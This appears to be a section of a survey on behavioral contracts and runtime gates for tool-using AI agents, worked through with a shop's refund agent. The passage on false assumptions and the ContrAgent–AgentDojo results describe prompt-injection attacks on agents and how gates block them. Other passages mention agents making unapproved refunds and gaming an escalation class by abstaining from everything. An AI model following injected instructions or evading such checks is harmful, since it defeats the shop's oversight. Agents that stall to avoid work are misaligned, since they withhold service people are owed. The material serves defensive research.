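Software engineers have a method for this called design by contract. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, credits it to a 1992 work by Bertrand Meyer (not the John-Jules Meyer of dynamic deontic logic). Each piece of code has a precondition, which must be true before anyone calls it, and a postcondition, which the code must make true by the time it finishes. An invariant has to stay true throughout. For the `refund` tool, these might be:

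```
precondition     the supervisor has approved this order and amount
postcondition    the customer has received exactly that amount
invariant        refunds on an order never exceed its price
```

If the agent calls `refund` without an approval, the agent is at fault. If it has an approval and the tool pays twice, the tool is at fault.

This works for one call at a time. The email rule doesn't fit because the agent sends the email after `refund` has finished. Assume-guarantee contracts instead divide responsibility over whole traces.

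### Assumptions and guarantees

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of traces. The assumption A contains the traces in which the environment (the tools, the customer, the supervisor and any other agents) does what the agent needs. The guarantee G contains the traces in which the agent does what it is responsible for. An agent implements the contract if every trace it can produce that lies in A also lies in G. In other words, all its traces lie in G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of traces outside A.

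The shop could use these two sets:

```
E    the service grants only refunds that the policy allows
R    the agent pays only refunds that the policy allows
```

An agent that pays only granted refunds implements the contract (E, R), because if the service grants only allowed refunds (E), the agent pays only allowed refunds (R). With the buggy service, both E and R fail, so the agent has kept its contract and the service is at fault.

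The contract requires nothing of the agent outside A, so guarantees that differ only there give the same contract. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) therefore replaces G with G ∪ ¬A, which gives the contract's saturated form. Here the saturated guarantee is "R or not E".

Xiao and colleagues call a contract consistent if some agent could implement it (G ∪ ¬A is not empty) and compatible if some environment could meet its assumption (A is not empty). Consistency is a weak test. Suppose a contract assumes that the service grants at least one refund, and requires the agent both to pay every granted refund and to pay none. The contract is still consistent, because an agent can satisfy it in runs where the service grants no refunds.

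One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines this for saturated contracts with assumptions A and guarantees G, where the second contract refines the first if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁. If a shop's current approval service handles requests up to $500 and answers within an hour, a new service that handles up to $1,000 and answers within a minute refines the old contract, so the shop can switch to it without changing the agent. A service that handles only requests up to $200 does not refine the old contract, even if it answers faster.

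Composition combines the contracts of several components into one for the whole system:

```
guarantee     G = G₁ ∩ G₂
assumption    A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)
```

Let Q be the assumption that the order database is correct, and suppose the service guarantees E whenever Q holds. The assumption for the agent and the service together is then Q, plus some traces that can't occur if the agent implements its contract. E drops out because the service guarantees it. So the shop only has to make sure the database is correct for every refund to comply with the policy.

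Composition is less helpful when two components rely on each other. Suppose one contract requires the agent to report the order date correctly as long as the service grants only allowed refunds, and the other requires the service to grant only allowed refunds as long as the agent reports the date correctly. If the agent sends a wrong date and the service grants a forbidden refund, both assumptions are false, so the trace satisfies both contracts.

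*Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2024) restricts contracts in ways that prevent this. For each agent, the other agents' guarantees must together imply its assumption, and the agent must not be able to break that assumption through its own output. All assumptions and guarantees must also be safety properties. If the agent sends the wrong date first, the service could still behave correctly for the rest of the run. In that possible trace only the agent is at fault, so the agent never implemented its contract. This argument requires knowing all the traces an agent can produce. The paper can meet that requirement because it models agents as machines with known states, but a monitor for a language model has only one trace to check.

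### How ContrAgent assigns fault

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, applies assume-guarantee contracts to single traces. It divides predicates into those the agent determines, such as its tool calls and their arguments, and those the environment determines, such as tool results, user input and permissions. In the refund contract, `refund` and `email` are agent predicates and `granted` is an environment predicate. An assumption may use only environment predicates, while a guarantee may use both.

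At each point in the run, a contract has one of three values:

- *Idle*: the environment has permanently violated the assumption.
- *Fail*: the assumption is not permanently violated, but the guarantee is.
- *Active*: neither of these has happened. The agent may still owe an email, for example.

At the end of the run, the contract is idle if the trace violates the assumption, fails if only the guarantee is violated, and otherwise stays active. Take a contract that assumes the approval service never returns an error and guarantees that no refund comes before approval:

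| Run | During the run | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, then refund | active | active |
| Refund without approval | fail | fail |
| Service error, then refund without approval | idle | idle |
| Refund without approval, then service error | fail, then idle | idle |

In the last run, the agent broke the rule while the service was still working, but the contract excuses it because of the later error. A gate would have blocked the refund at the time, but someone scoring the recorded run afterwards would find only a failure of the environment. Xiao and colleagues note that if an assumption depends on later events, attribution stays conditional until the run is over.

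If the contracts in a library can't all hold together, ContrAgent finds the smallest sets that clash. It reports a set as a conflict only if the assumptions in the set can all hold at the same time. For example, one contract may require each email to be copied to an account manager if the customer is a business, while another forbids such copies if the customer is a private person. These assumptions can't both hold, so ContrAgent doesn't report a conflict.

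### When the assumption is false

*Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) identifies the weakest possible contract as the one whose assumption is always false. Every agent implements it, including one that refunds everybody. The compatibility test catches this case, but it can't catch an assumption that could be true and isn't.

Suppose the shop's contract assumes that customers' messages contain no instructions for the agent. If an attacker puts an instruction in a message, the assumption is false and the contract no longer requires the agent to ask for approval. The agent then satisfies the contract whatever it does, so the contract doesn't protect the shop from the attack.

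ContrAgent reduces this danger while the agent runs, because it can withhold an input or a tool result that breaks an assumption. But withholding a result doesn't undo what the tool has already done, and nothing can be withheld in a recorded run. The agent may also cause an assumption to fail. If it sends the approval service a malformed order number and gets an error, the contract in the table becomes idle. Attributing errors to the environment doesn't prevent this, but the second condition in Dewes and Dimitrova would.

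Assuming as little as possible about the environment is probably safest. If the approval service is down, the agent can wait, so the approval rule needs no assumption. Xiao and colleagues use "true", which always holds, as the assumption in their refund example. The shop can use assumptions only for guarantees that the agent can't meet alone, such as paying only refunds that the policy allows.

### ContrAgent on two benchmarks

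Xiao and colleagues compared four setups on SOPBench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success is the share of permitted requests that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden requests that did not go through.

| Setup | Mean success | Mean safety |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
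| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Adding the procedure to the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted requests, especially when the procedure was long. The agent's success rate fell from 87% with one or two constraints to 18% with ten or more. ContrAgent adds nothing to the prompt, so its agent has no procedure to misread. The agent tries to do what the customer asks, and the gate stops it if necessary. Its success rate was at least 77% at every procedure length. ContrAgent still depends on the agent to finish the task, and success fell to 68% with the weaker Flash-Lite model.

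Xiao and colleagues also applied the contracts to recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. The contracts caught about 75% of unsafe runs overall, but only 54.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules missing from the library, but they don't explain why the same library did much better in the live test with that model.

ContrAgent's contracts for AgentDojo don't rely on tool results being honest. If a value such as an email address appears in a tool result but not in the user's message, ContrAgent treats it as untrusted and blocks any action with side effects on that target, unless the target is on a list of legitimate ones for the task. In a replay of recorded attacks on 22 models, with each run stopped at the first call ContrAgent would block, this reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

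The list of legitimate targets comes partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task. A shop has no reference solution when a customer writes in, so both figures are probably better than ContrAgent would achieve in practice. A replay also can't show what the agent would do after a block, so the attack counts as stopped even though a live agent might have found another way to carry it out.

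Most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call using only legitimate values, so ContrAgent had no untrusted target to flag. A second set of contracts, learned from the recorded attacks, reduced the attack success rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested these contracts on the same attacks they were learned from.

On GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one fewer harmless task. AgentDojo's built-in filter, which uses a language model to remove tools, did better, with 6.84% of attacks succeeding and the same share of tasks completed. But the filter takes about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent.

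None of these results shows how often an assumption failed, so they support the guarantees but not the division of responsibility. ContrAgent is derived from software by Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu also work.

### Contracts with a stated probability

A language model may keep a contract in one run and break it in the next. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) added probabilities to contracts long before such agents existed, and Bhardwaj applies a similar idea to them. A contract has preconditions, hard constraints, soft constraints and recovery steps for broken soft constraints. If the preconditions hold at the start, an agent satisfies the contract at level (p, δ, k) when both of these statements are true:

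- With probability at least p, the agent never breaks a hard constraint during the run.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With p = 0.95, an agent that makes an unapproved refund in one run out of twenty satisfies the contract. That failure rate may be acceptable for tone, but for payments the shop would be better off with a gate.

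Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. Over 100 steps, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of making no mistakes. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance that none goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. This second figure includes runs in which the agent makes mistakes but repairs them all. The 37% is correct only if the steps are independent, but an agent that misreads the refund policy is likely to make the same mistake at every refund.

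The paper's other main result concerns drift, a score from 0 to 1 that combines broken constraints with changes in the agent's mix of actions. Bhardwaj assumes that the score D follows this equation:

```
dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW
```

Here α raises drift, γ lowers it through recovery, and dW is random noise. Average drift settles at α/γ. This return to α/γ is built into the equation, so the theorem doesn't show that a real agent behaves this way. Bhardwaj's condition γ > α is also weak, because it only keeps the long-run average below 1, the highest possible score.

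The measurements don't support the equation very well. GPT-5.2's drift stayed around 0.083 for eight turns but then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth and last turn, when it should have been leveling off. Turning off recovery should have increased drift, but each of the four models tested had the same average drift, to three decimal places, with recovery on, with recovery off, and with no constraints at all. This is hard to explain if, as the paper states, each version of the contract had its own independent sessions.

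In the main experiment, seven models gave financial advice with and without a contract. GPT-4o-mini graded both groups against the same constraints and found 6.15 soft violations per session with the contract and 0.10 without it. Because the constraints were the same, Bhardwaj's argument that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed doesn't explain the difference. Either the contract made the agents worse at following soft constraints, or the grading differed in some way. Hard compliance was 97.3% with the contract and 96.1% without. The monitor logged hard violations but didn't block them, so the experiment doesn't test what blocking them would achieve.

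Bhardwaj also gives conditions for composing contracts in a chain of agents. If five agents each keep their contracts with probability 0.95 and each of four handovers works with probability 0.98, the chain works with probability at least 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 71%. This assumes independent failures, and Bhardwaj warns that the figure may be too optimistic if the agents use the same model. But if all five agents fail on the same 5% of cases, the chain does better than 71%, because no agent fails in the other 95%. A shared model is more dangerous when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

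Another of these conditions is too strict for the shop. It requires that no action allowed to one agent be forbidden to the next. If the approval service were itself an agent, the shop would want it to grant approvals but not pay refunds, and would want the refund agent to pay refunds but not grant approvals. The condition rules out this basic separation of duties.

### Budgets under delegation

An agent can follow every rule about refunds and still run up a large bill. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. The paper's contracts specify inputs, outputs, available skills, resource budgets, a time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions.

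In one experiment, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. They used 90% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with a contract than without one. However, the agents with the contract were allowed three rounds of revision instead of six, and they also saw their remaining budget, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the token budget. They solved 52.9% of the problems with the contract and 60.0% without it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the contract could still have lowered the success rate.

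Ye and Tan require that when an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out add up to no more than its own. An agent with 100,000 tokens could give three workers 30,000 each and keep 10,000 in reserve. Workers can delegate under the same rule, so the original limit applies however many agents join. If a worker runs out, the system stops it, and Ye and Tan hold the agent that divided the budget responsible.

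They report no violations of this rule in 50 trials with three agents. But the rule applies to the budgets that the system hands out, and software can always make those add up. Actual use is harder to control, because the system can count the tokens a model call used only after the call finishes. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. On a total budget of 100,000 tokens, that 16,000-token overrun would exceed the 10–15% reserve that Ye and Tan describe as typical. To stay within the total, the delegating agent would have to cap the length of each call and hold back enough for every worker to overrun by one call.

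## What keeps a contract from becoming a script?

A contract can be so detailed that it leaves the agent only one way to do the task, because the definition sets no minimum number of traces that a contract must accept. The refund contract leaves the agent plenty of room, which we can measure by counting the traces it accepts.

### Counting the runs a contract accepts

Suppose again that the supervisor grants every request, and ignore the arguments. Five tools then give 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences of six calls. We can count the acceptable ones with the refund contract's automaton. Let N, A and O be the number of sequences that end in "not approved", "approved, nothing owed" and "approved, email owed". Each extra call changes these numbers according to the automaton's table. For example, three of the five tools leave "not approved" unchanged, so N triples:

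```
new N = 3N
new A = N + 4A + O
new O = A + 4O
```

| Calls | Not approved (N) | Approved, nothing owed (A) | Approved, email owed (O) | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 27 | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| 4 | 81 | 190 | 82 | 272 |
| 5 | 243 | 923 | 518 | 1,441 |
| 6 | 729 | 4,453 | 2,995 | 7,448 |

After six calls, 729 + 4,453 + 2,995 = 8,177 sequences satisfy the approval rule. In 2,995 of these, a required email has not yet been sent, so 5,182 satisfy both rules. A six-call script accepts only one sequence. Having 5,182 sequences available is about the same as choosing freely among 4.16 tools at every step (4.16⁶ ≈ 5,182), so the two rules together reduce the agent's choice by less than one tool per step.

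The count is a poor measure of whether the remaining runs are useful. The agent pays no refund in 4,096 of the 5,182 runs and pays one in the other 1,086. If the shop requires the email to be the next call after a refund, the total falls only 11%, to 4,610, but the accepted runs with a refund fall from 1,086 to 514. A ban on `lookup_order` is even worse. As the only rule, it accepts 4,096 of the 15,625 sequences, but the agent can't look at the order in any of them.

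The count also leaves out the arguments of each call, so a contract that fixed every word of the email would score the same as one that left the wording open. The score depends on the length of the run, too. The refund contract accepts 37% of five-call sequences, 33% of six-call sequences and close to 25% of very long ones, although the number of accepted sequences keeps growing.

Counting the runs that someone might want is more informative. In 160 of the six-call sequences, the agent gets one approval, pays one refund and sends one email, in that order, and uses the other three calls for lookups and policy checks. The refund contract accepts all 160 of these sequences, or 80 with the stricter email rule.

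### Models that allow whatever no rule excludes

Researchers who study business processes faced this problem long before language models, because companies also want to constrain their employees without dictating every step. A procedural model, such as a flowchart, shows the steps available at each point and is usually read as forbidding anything it doesn't show. A declarative model lists constraints and allows anything they don't rule out.

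Declare, a declarative language from 2007, builds its constraints from LTLf templates. The refund contract needs two of them (`get_approval` here means a call that returned "granted"):

```
Precedence(get_approval, refund)
Response(refund, send_email)
```

Thomas Hildebrandt and Raghava Rao Mukkamala introduced another declarative notation, dynamic condition response (DCR) graphs, in 2010. Each event has three marks, which record whether it has happened, whether it is still required, and whether it is part of the process. Arrows between events change these marks or depend on them. For the shop, a "condition" arrow from approval to refund blocks the refund until the approval has happened, and a "response" arrow from refund to email marks the email as required once the refund happens. The run may end when no event in the process is still required. If the customer asks for no contact, an "exclude"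 arrow can remove the email from the process, so the agent may stop without sending it. This waiver is a separate arrow, whereas the temporal formula made it part of the duty to send the email.

*On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (Alman, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) combines flowcharts and constraints into a process frame, which sets limits for software that decides for itself how to run a company's processes. Each part of the frame applies only to the activities it names. To check a trace against a part, we delete every activity the part doesn't name and test whether the part accepts what is left. The frame accepts the trace if every part does.

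A frame can consist of a single flowchart that runs from approval to refund to email. This frame accepts trace A because the flowchart doesn't cover the order lookup or the policy check. Of the six-call sequences, it accepts exactly the 160 above. If the flowchart named all five tools, it would cover every call and accept only one run. An open contract can therefore include a fixed procedure if the procedure names few activities.

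Parts of a contract that are harmless separately can be strict together. Alman and colleagues give an abstract example that can be adapted to the shop. Suppose one part allows at most one email per case, to spare customers, and another requires an email after every refund. Neither part forbids the agent from first emailing to ask which parcel arrived broken, but once it has done so, it can't pay the refund, because the required email would be its second.

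### A script in a declarative language

Writing a contract in a declarative language does not by itself keep it from becoming a script. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn a large class of flowcharts into Declare constraints that accept exactly the same runs.

The flowcharts are workflow nets, in which tokens move between places. A step can happen when there is a token in every place before it. It removes those tokens and puts one in every place after it. The method requires the net to be safe (no place ever holds more than one token) and sound (every run can finish, nothing is left over when it does, and every step can occur in some run). The translation uses only three templates:

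| Template | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AtMostOne(x) | G(x → ¬X F x) | x happens at most once. |
| End(x) | G F x | The last event is x. |
| AlternatePrecedence(y, x) | G(x → Y(¬x S y)) | Every x needs a y before it, with no other x in between. |

All three formulas, or equivalents, appeared earlier as rules for the refund agent. The third was the rule that each approval covers only one refund.

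The method writes one constraint for each place in the net. A step that takes the token from the starting place can happen only once, and a step that fills the final place has to come last. For every other place, a step may take a token only if some earlier step put one there and no step has taken it since. If we draw trace A as a chain of five steps, we get:

```
AtMostOne(lookup_order)
AlternatePrecedence(lookup_order, check_policy)
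AlternatePrecedence(check_policy, get_approval)
AlternatePrecedence(get_approval, refund)
AlternatePrecedence(refund, send_email)
End(send_email)
```

The agent may look up the order only once, so it may check the policy only once, and so on down the chain. The run has to end with an email, which needs a refund, which needs an approval, all the way back to the lookup. Only trace A satisfies all six lines. (Workflow nets can also contain choices and loops, so most of them accept more than one run.)

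A reviewer who read the six lines one at a time might approve each of them, since none looks like a script. The lines also permit something they should restrict. None of them mentions the store-credit tool, so if the shop connects it, the agent may hand out store credit at any point before the final email, even though it is still forbidden to look at the order a second time.

### Choices that narrow or widen a contract

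Because the language doesn't determine whether a contract becomes a script, the choice of individual rules has to. A rule can name tools or their effects. A rule about the `refund` tool doesn't cover store credit, but "no money or credit leaves the shop before approval" does. A rule that requires a call to `check_policy` is too strict, because it rejects an agent that read the same policy with another tool. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* keeps tool names out of the contract. Tests and gateway settings refer to the contract's numbered rules, but the contract never refers to them, so engineers can rename a tool without changing the contract. However, somebody has to classify each new tool as a payment or not, and until they do, the rule about money doesn't apply to it.

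Requiring the email "next" rather than "eventually" halved the number of useful runs above, though the change looks smaller. The stricter rule rejects an agent that looks up the customer's address between the refund and the email. The shop usually has a narrower worry, which it can state directly. For example, it can set a deadline to prevent a long delay, or ban a second refund before the email is sent.

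A contract can also require one reference result when several would be acceptable. Suppose the reference result for a damaged parcel is a refund of $30, and the approval service is down. Comparing results with the reference would then fail every agent that doesn't pay, including one that hands the case to a human. The outcome classes in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* would allow the handover. Under that methodology, an agent that doesn't resolve a request can abstain because evidence is missing, escalate to a person accountable for the decision, or ask the caller to clarify. The contract also distinguishes a search that found nothing from a search that failed. If the approval service times out, the agent may not treat the lack of an answer as a refusal. It must abstain or escalate, and say what is missing.

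An agent can exploit such a class by escalating everything, so the methodology tracks the rate of avoidable abstentions in live use. This is sensible, but nobody has yet shown how well it works. The paper's two case studies illustrate the method but, as the paper notes, are not controlled experiments.

Explicit exceptions also widen a contract. The waiver for customers who want no contact allows runs that the email rule alone would reject. An exception such as "unless an email would be inappropriate" allows those runs too, but it also allows any run in which the agent skips the email because sending it is inconvenient.

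Finally, some rules are only preferences. The shop might like the agent to check the policy before asking the supervisor, without wanting to reject a run that skips this step. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* sets different standards for different rules. An agent must follow the safety and abstention rules in every repeated trial of a scenario, while the example contract requires only 95% on quality rules. If a grader can't reach a verdict, the trial counts as a failure for a safety rule but is left out of the count for a quality rule. Separate standards prevent good results on quality rules from making up for an unapproved payment, as they could if the contract combined everything into one score.

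### Rules copied from a reference run

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use such a score. Their language is a first-order temporal logic over tool calls, and each constraint has a weight. The compliance score is:

```
C = 1 − (weight of violated constraints) / (weight of all constraints)
```

Their benchmark has twelve kinds of procedure, such as loops, branches and lists whose items each need processing. The tools have names like `tool_a` and do fixed arithmetic. For every task, a program carries out the procedure, records the calls as a reference trace, and derives six layers of constraints from it:

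| Layer | What it checks | Weight per constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes the right branch and avoids the forbidden one. | 2.0 |
| 2 | Arguments match those given in the prompt. | 1.5 |
| 3 | The whole sequence of calls is in order. | 4.0 |
| 4 | Pairs of calls are in order. | 3.0 |
| 5 | The number of calls to each tool is right. | 3.0 |
| 6 | All arguments match exactly, including computed ones. | 1.0 |

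The prompt spells out the procedure, so copying the reference is part of the task here, and the constraints are fair. The same method would work badly for the refund agent. Suppose we derive layers 3 to 5 from trace A, with one constraint for the whole order, one for each neighboring pair and one for each tool's count. The weights add up to 4 + 4 × 3 + 5 × 3 = 31. An agent that skips the policy check, which the shop's contract allows, breaks constraints with a total weight of 13 and scores 0.58. An agent that makes all five calls but pays the refund just before the approval breaks constraints with a total weight of 7 and scores 0.77. The worse run scores higher because the score measures resemblance to trace A.

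Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. In the baseline, they only scored each run after it finished. With block-and-warn, the software blocks a call that violates a constraint and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it exactly. With soft-block, the agent can't override the block, and the software ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

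| Model | Correct answers, baseline | Compliance, baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 32.5% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
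| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised the average from 0.76 to 0.85. With soft-block, the average was 0.75, and it was the worst setting for three models (four in the paper's text, but three in its results). Forced termination gives the agent no chance to recover, and the run is missing every call the agent would have made later.

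The right response depends on which kind of rule the agent broke. A rule such as "no refund before approval" is useless if the call goes through on the second attempt, but ending the run is unreasonable when the rule only copies the order of a reference trace. In AgentLTL, each constraint can have its own severity, from logging a warning to stopping the run, so the shop could treat the two rules differently.

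Many of the benchmark's order constraints seem to be of the copied kind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of baseline runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the whole sequence. Block-and-warn raised average compliance by nine points and correct answers by only about two. The tools keep no state, so the order of calls often can't affect the result. In one procedure, the agent calls `tool_b` on even numbers and `tool_c` on odd ones and adds up the results. If the list is 4, 7, an agent that handles the 7 first gets the same sum but breaks the order constraints. Elkoussy and Perez interpret many of the order violations as shortcuts, in which models batch or skip calls. That may also be true, but the score doesn't show whether a violation is a shortcut or a harmless rearrangement.

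They also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simpler tasks. On kinds of procedure left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. On familiar procedures with unfamiliar tool names, correct answers rose from 23.1% to 61.5%. On the full benchmark, they rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The model still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching.

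These gains are large for so little training, and simple memorization of tool names is unlikely to explain them. It is harder to tell how much the constraints contributed, because compliance made up only half of the reward. Correct answers made up a quarter, and closeness to the reference trace made up the last quarter, so the model earned reward for imitating the trace even where no constraint required it.

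To find out whether a rule is policy or a copy, we can ask who would object if the agent broke it and everything else went well. Here are some rules that one could read off trace A:

| Rule derived from trace A | Would the shop object to a breach? |
|---|---|
| The approval comes before the refund. | Yes, this is one of its two requirements. |
| The email comes after the refund. | Yes, but an additional, earlier email is fine. |
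| The order lookup comes before the policy check. | No. |
| The agent looks up exactly one order. | No, since a customer may have three. |
| The agent pays exactly one refund. | Perhaps. Someone has to ask the shop. |
| The refund is for the order and amount approved. | Yes, but as a match between two calls, not as "order 17, $30". |

Using many recorded runs instead of one doesn't remove the problem. Barbaro and colleagues used an algorithm to derive a workflow from records of 975 building-permit applications in the Netherlands, then translated it into 129 constraints. Of these, 77 were broken by at least one application, although the workflow came from the same applications. Some of the breaches may be mistakes by officials and others legitimate routes that the algorithm missed, and only someone who knows the permit rules can tell which.

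### Testing for rules that are too strict

Reading a contract line by line won't reveal all this, as the six Declare constraints showed, so the shop should also run the contract on traces whose correct verdict it already knows. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for verifiers, programs that judge whether an agent has completed a task. It starts from a reference solution and creates near-misses, which must fail, by removing one step or moving one argument to a neighboring value. It also creates equivalents, which must pass, by adding something harmless, such as an extra call that only reads data.

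Here is such a test for three versions of the refund contract, all of which ignore arguments. The shop accepts the supervisor's knowledge of the policy as sufficient, so the agent may skip `check_policy`.

| Run | Right verdict | Two requirements | Email must come next | Script from trace A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Trace A with a lookup between refund and email | accept | accept | reject | reject |
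| Trace A without the policy check | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Lookup, approval denied, email to explain | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Trace B (refund before approval) | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Trace C (no email) | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Trace A, but the refund is for another order | reject | accept | accept | accept |

All three versions would get full marks if they were tested only on traces A, B and C. The valid alternatives show that two of them are too strict. The last row shows a gap in all three. It also shows that a script isn't necessarily safer, since the script rejects an extra lookup but lets the agent refund the wrong order.

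Zhang and colleagues also check their tests by deleting one check from the verifier and seeing whether some run exposes the deletion. Without the approval rule, the shop's contract accepts trace B, and without the email rule it accepts trace C, so this set of runs tests both rules. The shop can also test whether its runs catch excessive strictness by tightening a rule and seeing whether some valid run fails. For example, changing "eventually" to "next" in the email rule makes the run with the extra lookup fail.

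They applied their method to 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. The benchmark's verifier judged every candidate correctly on 89 tasks and accepted at least one near-miss on 33. On 23 of the other 24, it gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. It never rejected an equivalent candidate, but this is only weak evidence that it isn't too strict, because τ²-bench mostly compares final database states, which an extra read can't change. Tests of a trajectory contract need more varied alternatives, with different orders, tools and outcomes.

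Verifiers that language models write tend to be too strict. In the same paper, a coding agent wrote verifiers without seeing any solutions. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the verifiers written with the paper's guidance accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. On τ²-bench, agreement with the official verdicts was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Zhang and colleagues removed nine short principles for writing verifiers, agreement fell to 0.25 because the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct runs. One principle is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. For example, a verifier should check an error's type rather than its exact message.

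Human authors also make this mistake. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which 93 developers screened 1,699 programming tasks from SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. Records of successful runs are a good source of alternatives to try. If nearly every successful run breaks a rule, as happens with one rule in τ²-bench, the rule is worth rechecking before anyone enforces it.

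The set of runs should also include one in which the agent refuses or does nothing. Elkoussy and Perez tested a rule that every name, file path and number in an answer about a code repository must appear in some tool result. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from retrieved evidence, the share of answers that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of all answers were both correct and supported. The rule worked as written, but testing it on a refusal would have shown in advance that it needed a companion rule about finishing the task.

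Software that enforces a contract can be stricter than the contract. Control theorists call a gate that blocks no more than it must a "least restrictive supervisor", but even this gate must block any run that the contract rejects.

### When a script is the better choice

All this assumes that the shop wants to leave some decisions to the agent, but for many tasks it has no reason to. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of fetching eight web pages, summarizing each one and writing a report. If the model decides what to do next, it may fetch the first page twice, forget the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop makes none of these mistakes. Qi and colleagues argue that because a model samples each decision from a probability distribution, every step carries some chance of error, which accumulates over a long task. A stronger model makes errors less often but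 can't guarantee that the loop runs eight times.

One proposal is to write the control flow as an ordinary program that calls the model only for reasoning or writing. The program doesn't have to fix every step in advance. It can ask the model which stage should come next and branch on the answer, or let the model explore freely up to a maximum number of steps. This design also limits how much the model has to read. When a part of the program finishes, only a summary of its work remains, so the text given to the model grows with the depth of the program rather than the number of steps taken.

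For the refund agent, one clear advantage of a program over a contract is that it can call `send_email` itself after every refund. A gate that only blocks calls can't send an email the agent forgot. If all the shop's refunds follow the same five steps, a script is probably the better design. Qi and colleagues limit their claim to tasks whose structure is known, and accept that exploratory work may go better with the model in charge.

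Their evidence is promising but thin. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, their agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps, and the best other system they list scored 80.4%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the program, because the agents may also differ in their prompts and tools.

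They also go too far in concluding that the program must control the workflow. Their reason is that a rule is certain to hold only if its enforcement doesn't rely on the model's compliance. A gate on tool calls also meets that condition, and it can leave the order of the other steps open.

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 97 banking tasks with five models. One agent had only the benchmark's standard prompt. Another also had three skill files that described the bank's procedures in plain language. A third ran inside a state machine with phases such as triage, verification, planning and execution, and could use only the tools of its current phase. The agents either received exactly the documents they needed or had to search for them.

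When the agents had the right documents, the state machine significantly reduced task success for four of the five models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, success fell from 46% to 20%. The state machine was also meant to guarantee that the agent verified a customer's identity before changing anything, but it didn't do this reliably. The software had to infer the current phase, and when it inferred the wrong one, a change could get through before verification.

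The skill files made almost no difference to success overall. Across all conditions, there were 73 cases in which only the agent with skill files succeeded and 71 in which only the standard agent did. Agents with skill files did worse than standard agents when they were given the right documents (36 cases to 49), but better when they had to search for them (37 to 22). Lim and colleagues conclude that written procedures help when they make up for information that the agent lacks. The files also made the arguments of the agents' changes more accurate in all ten combinations of model and document access.

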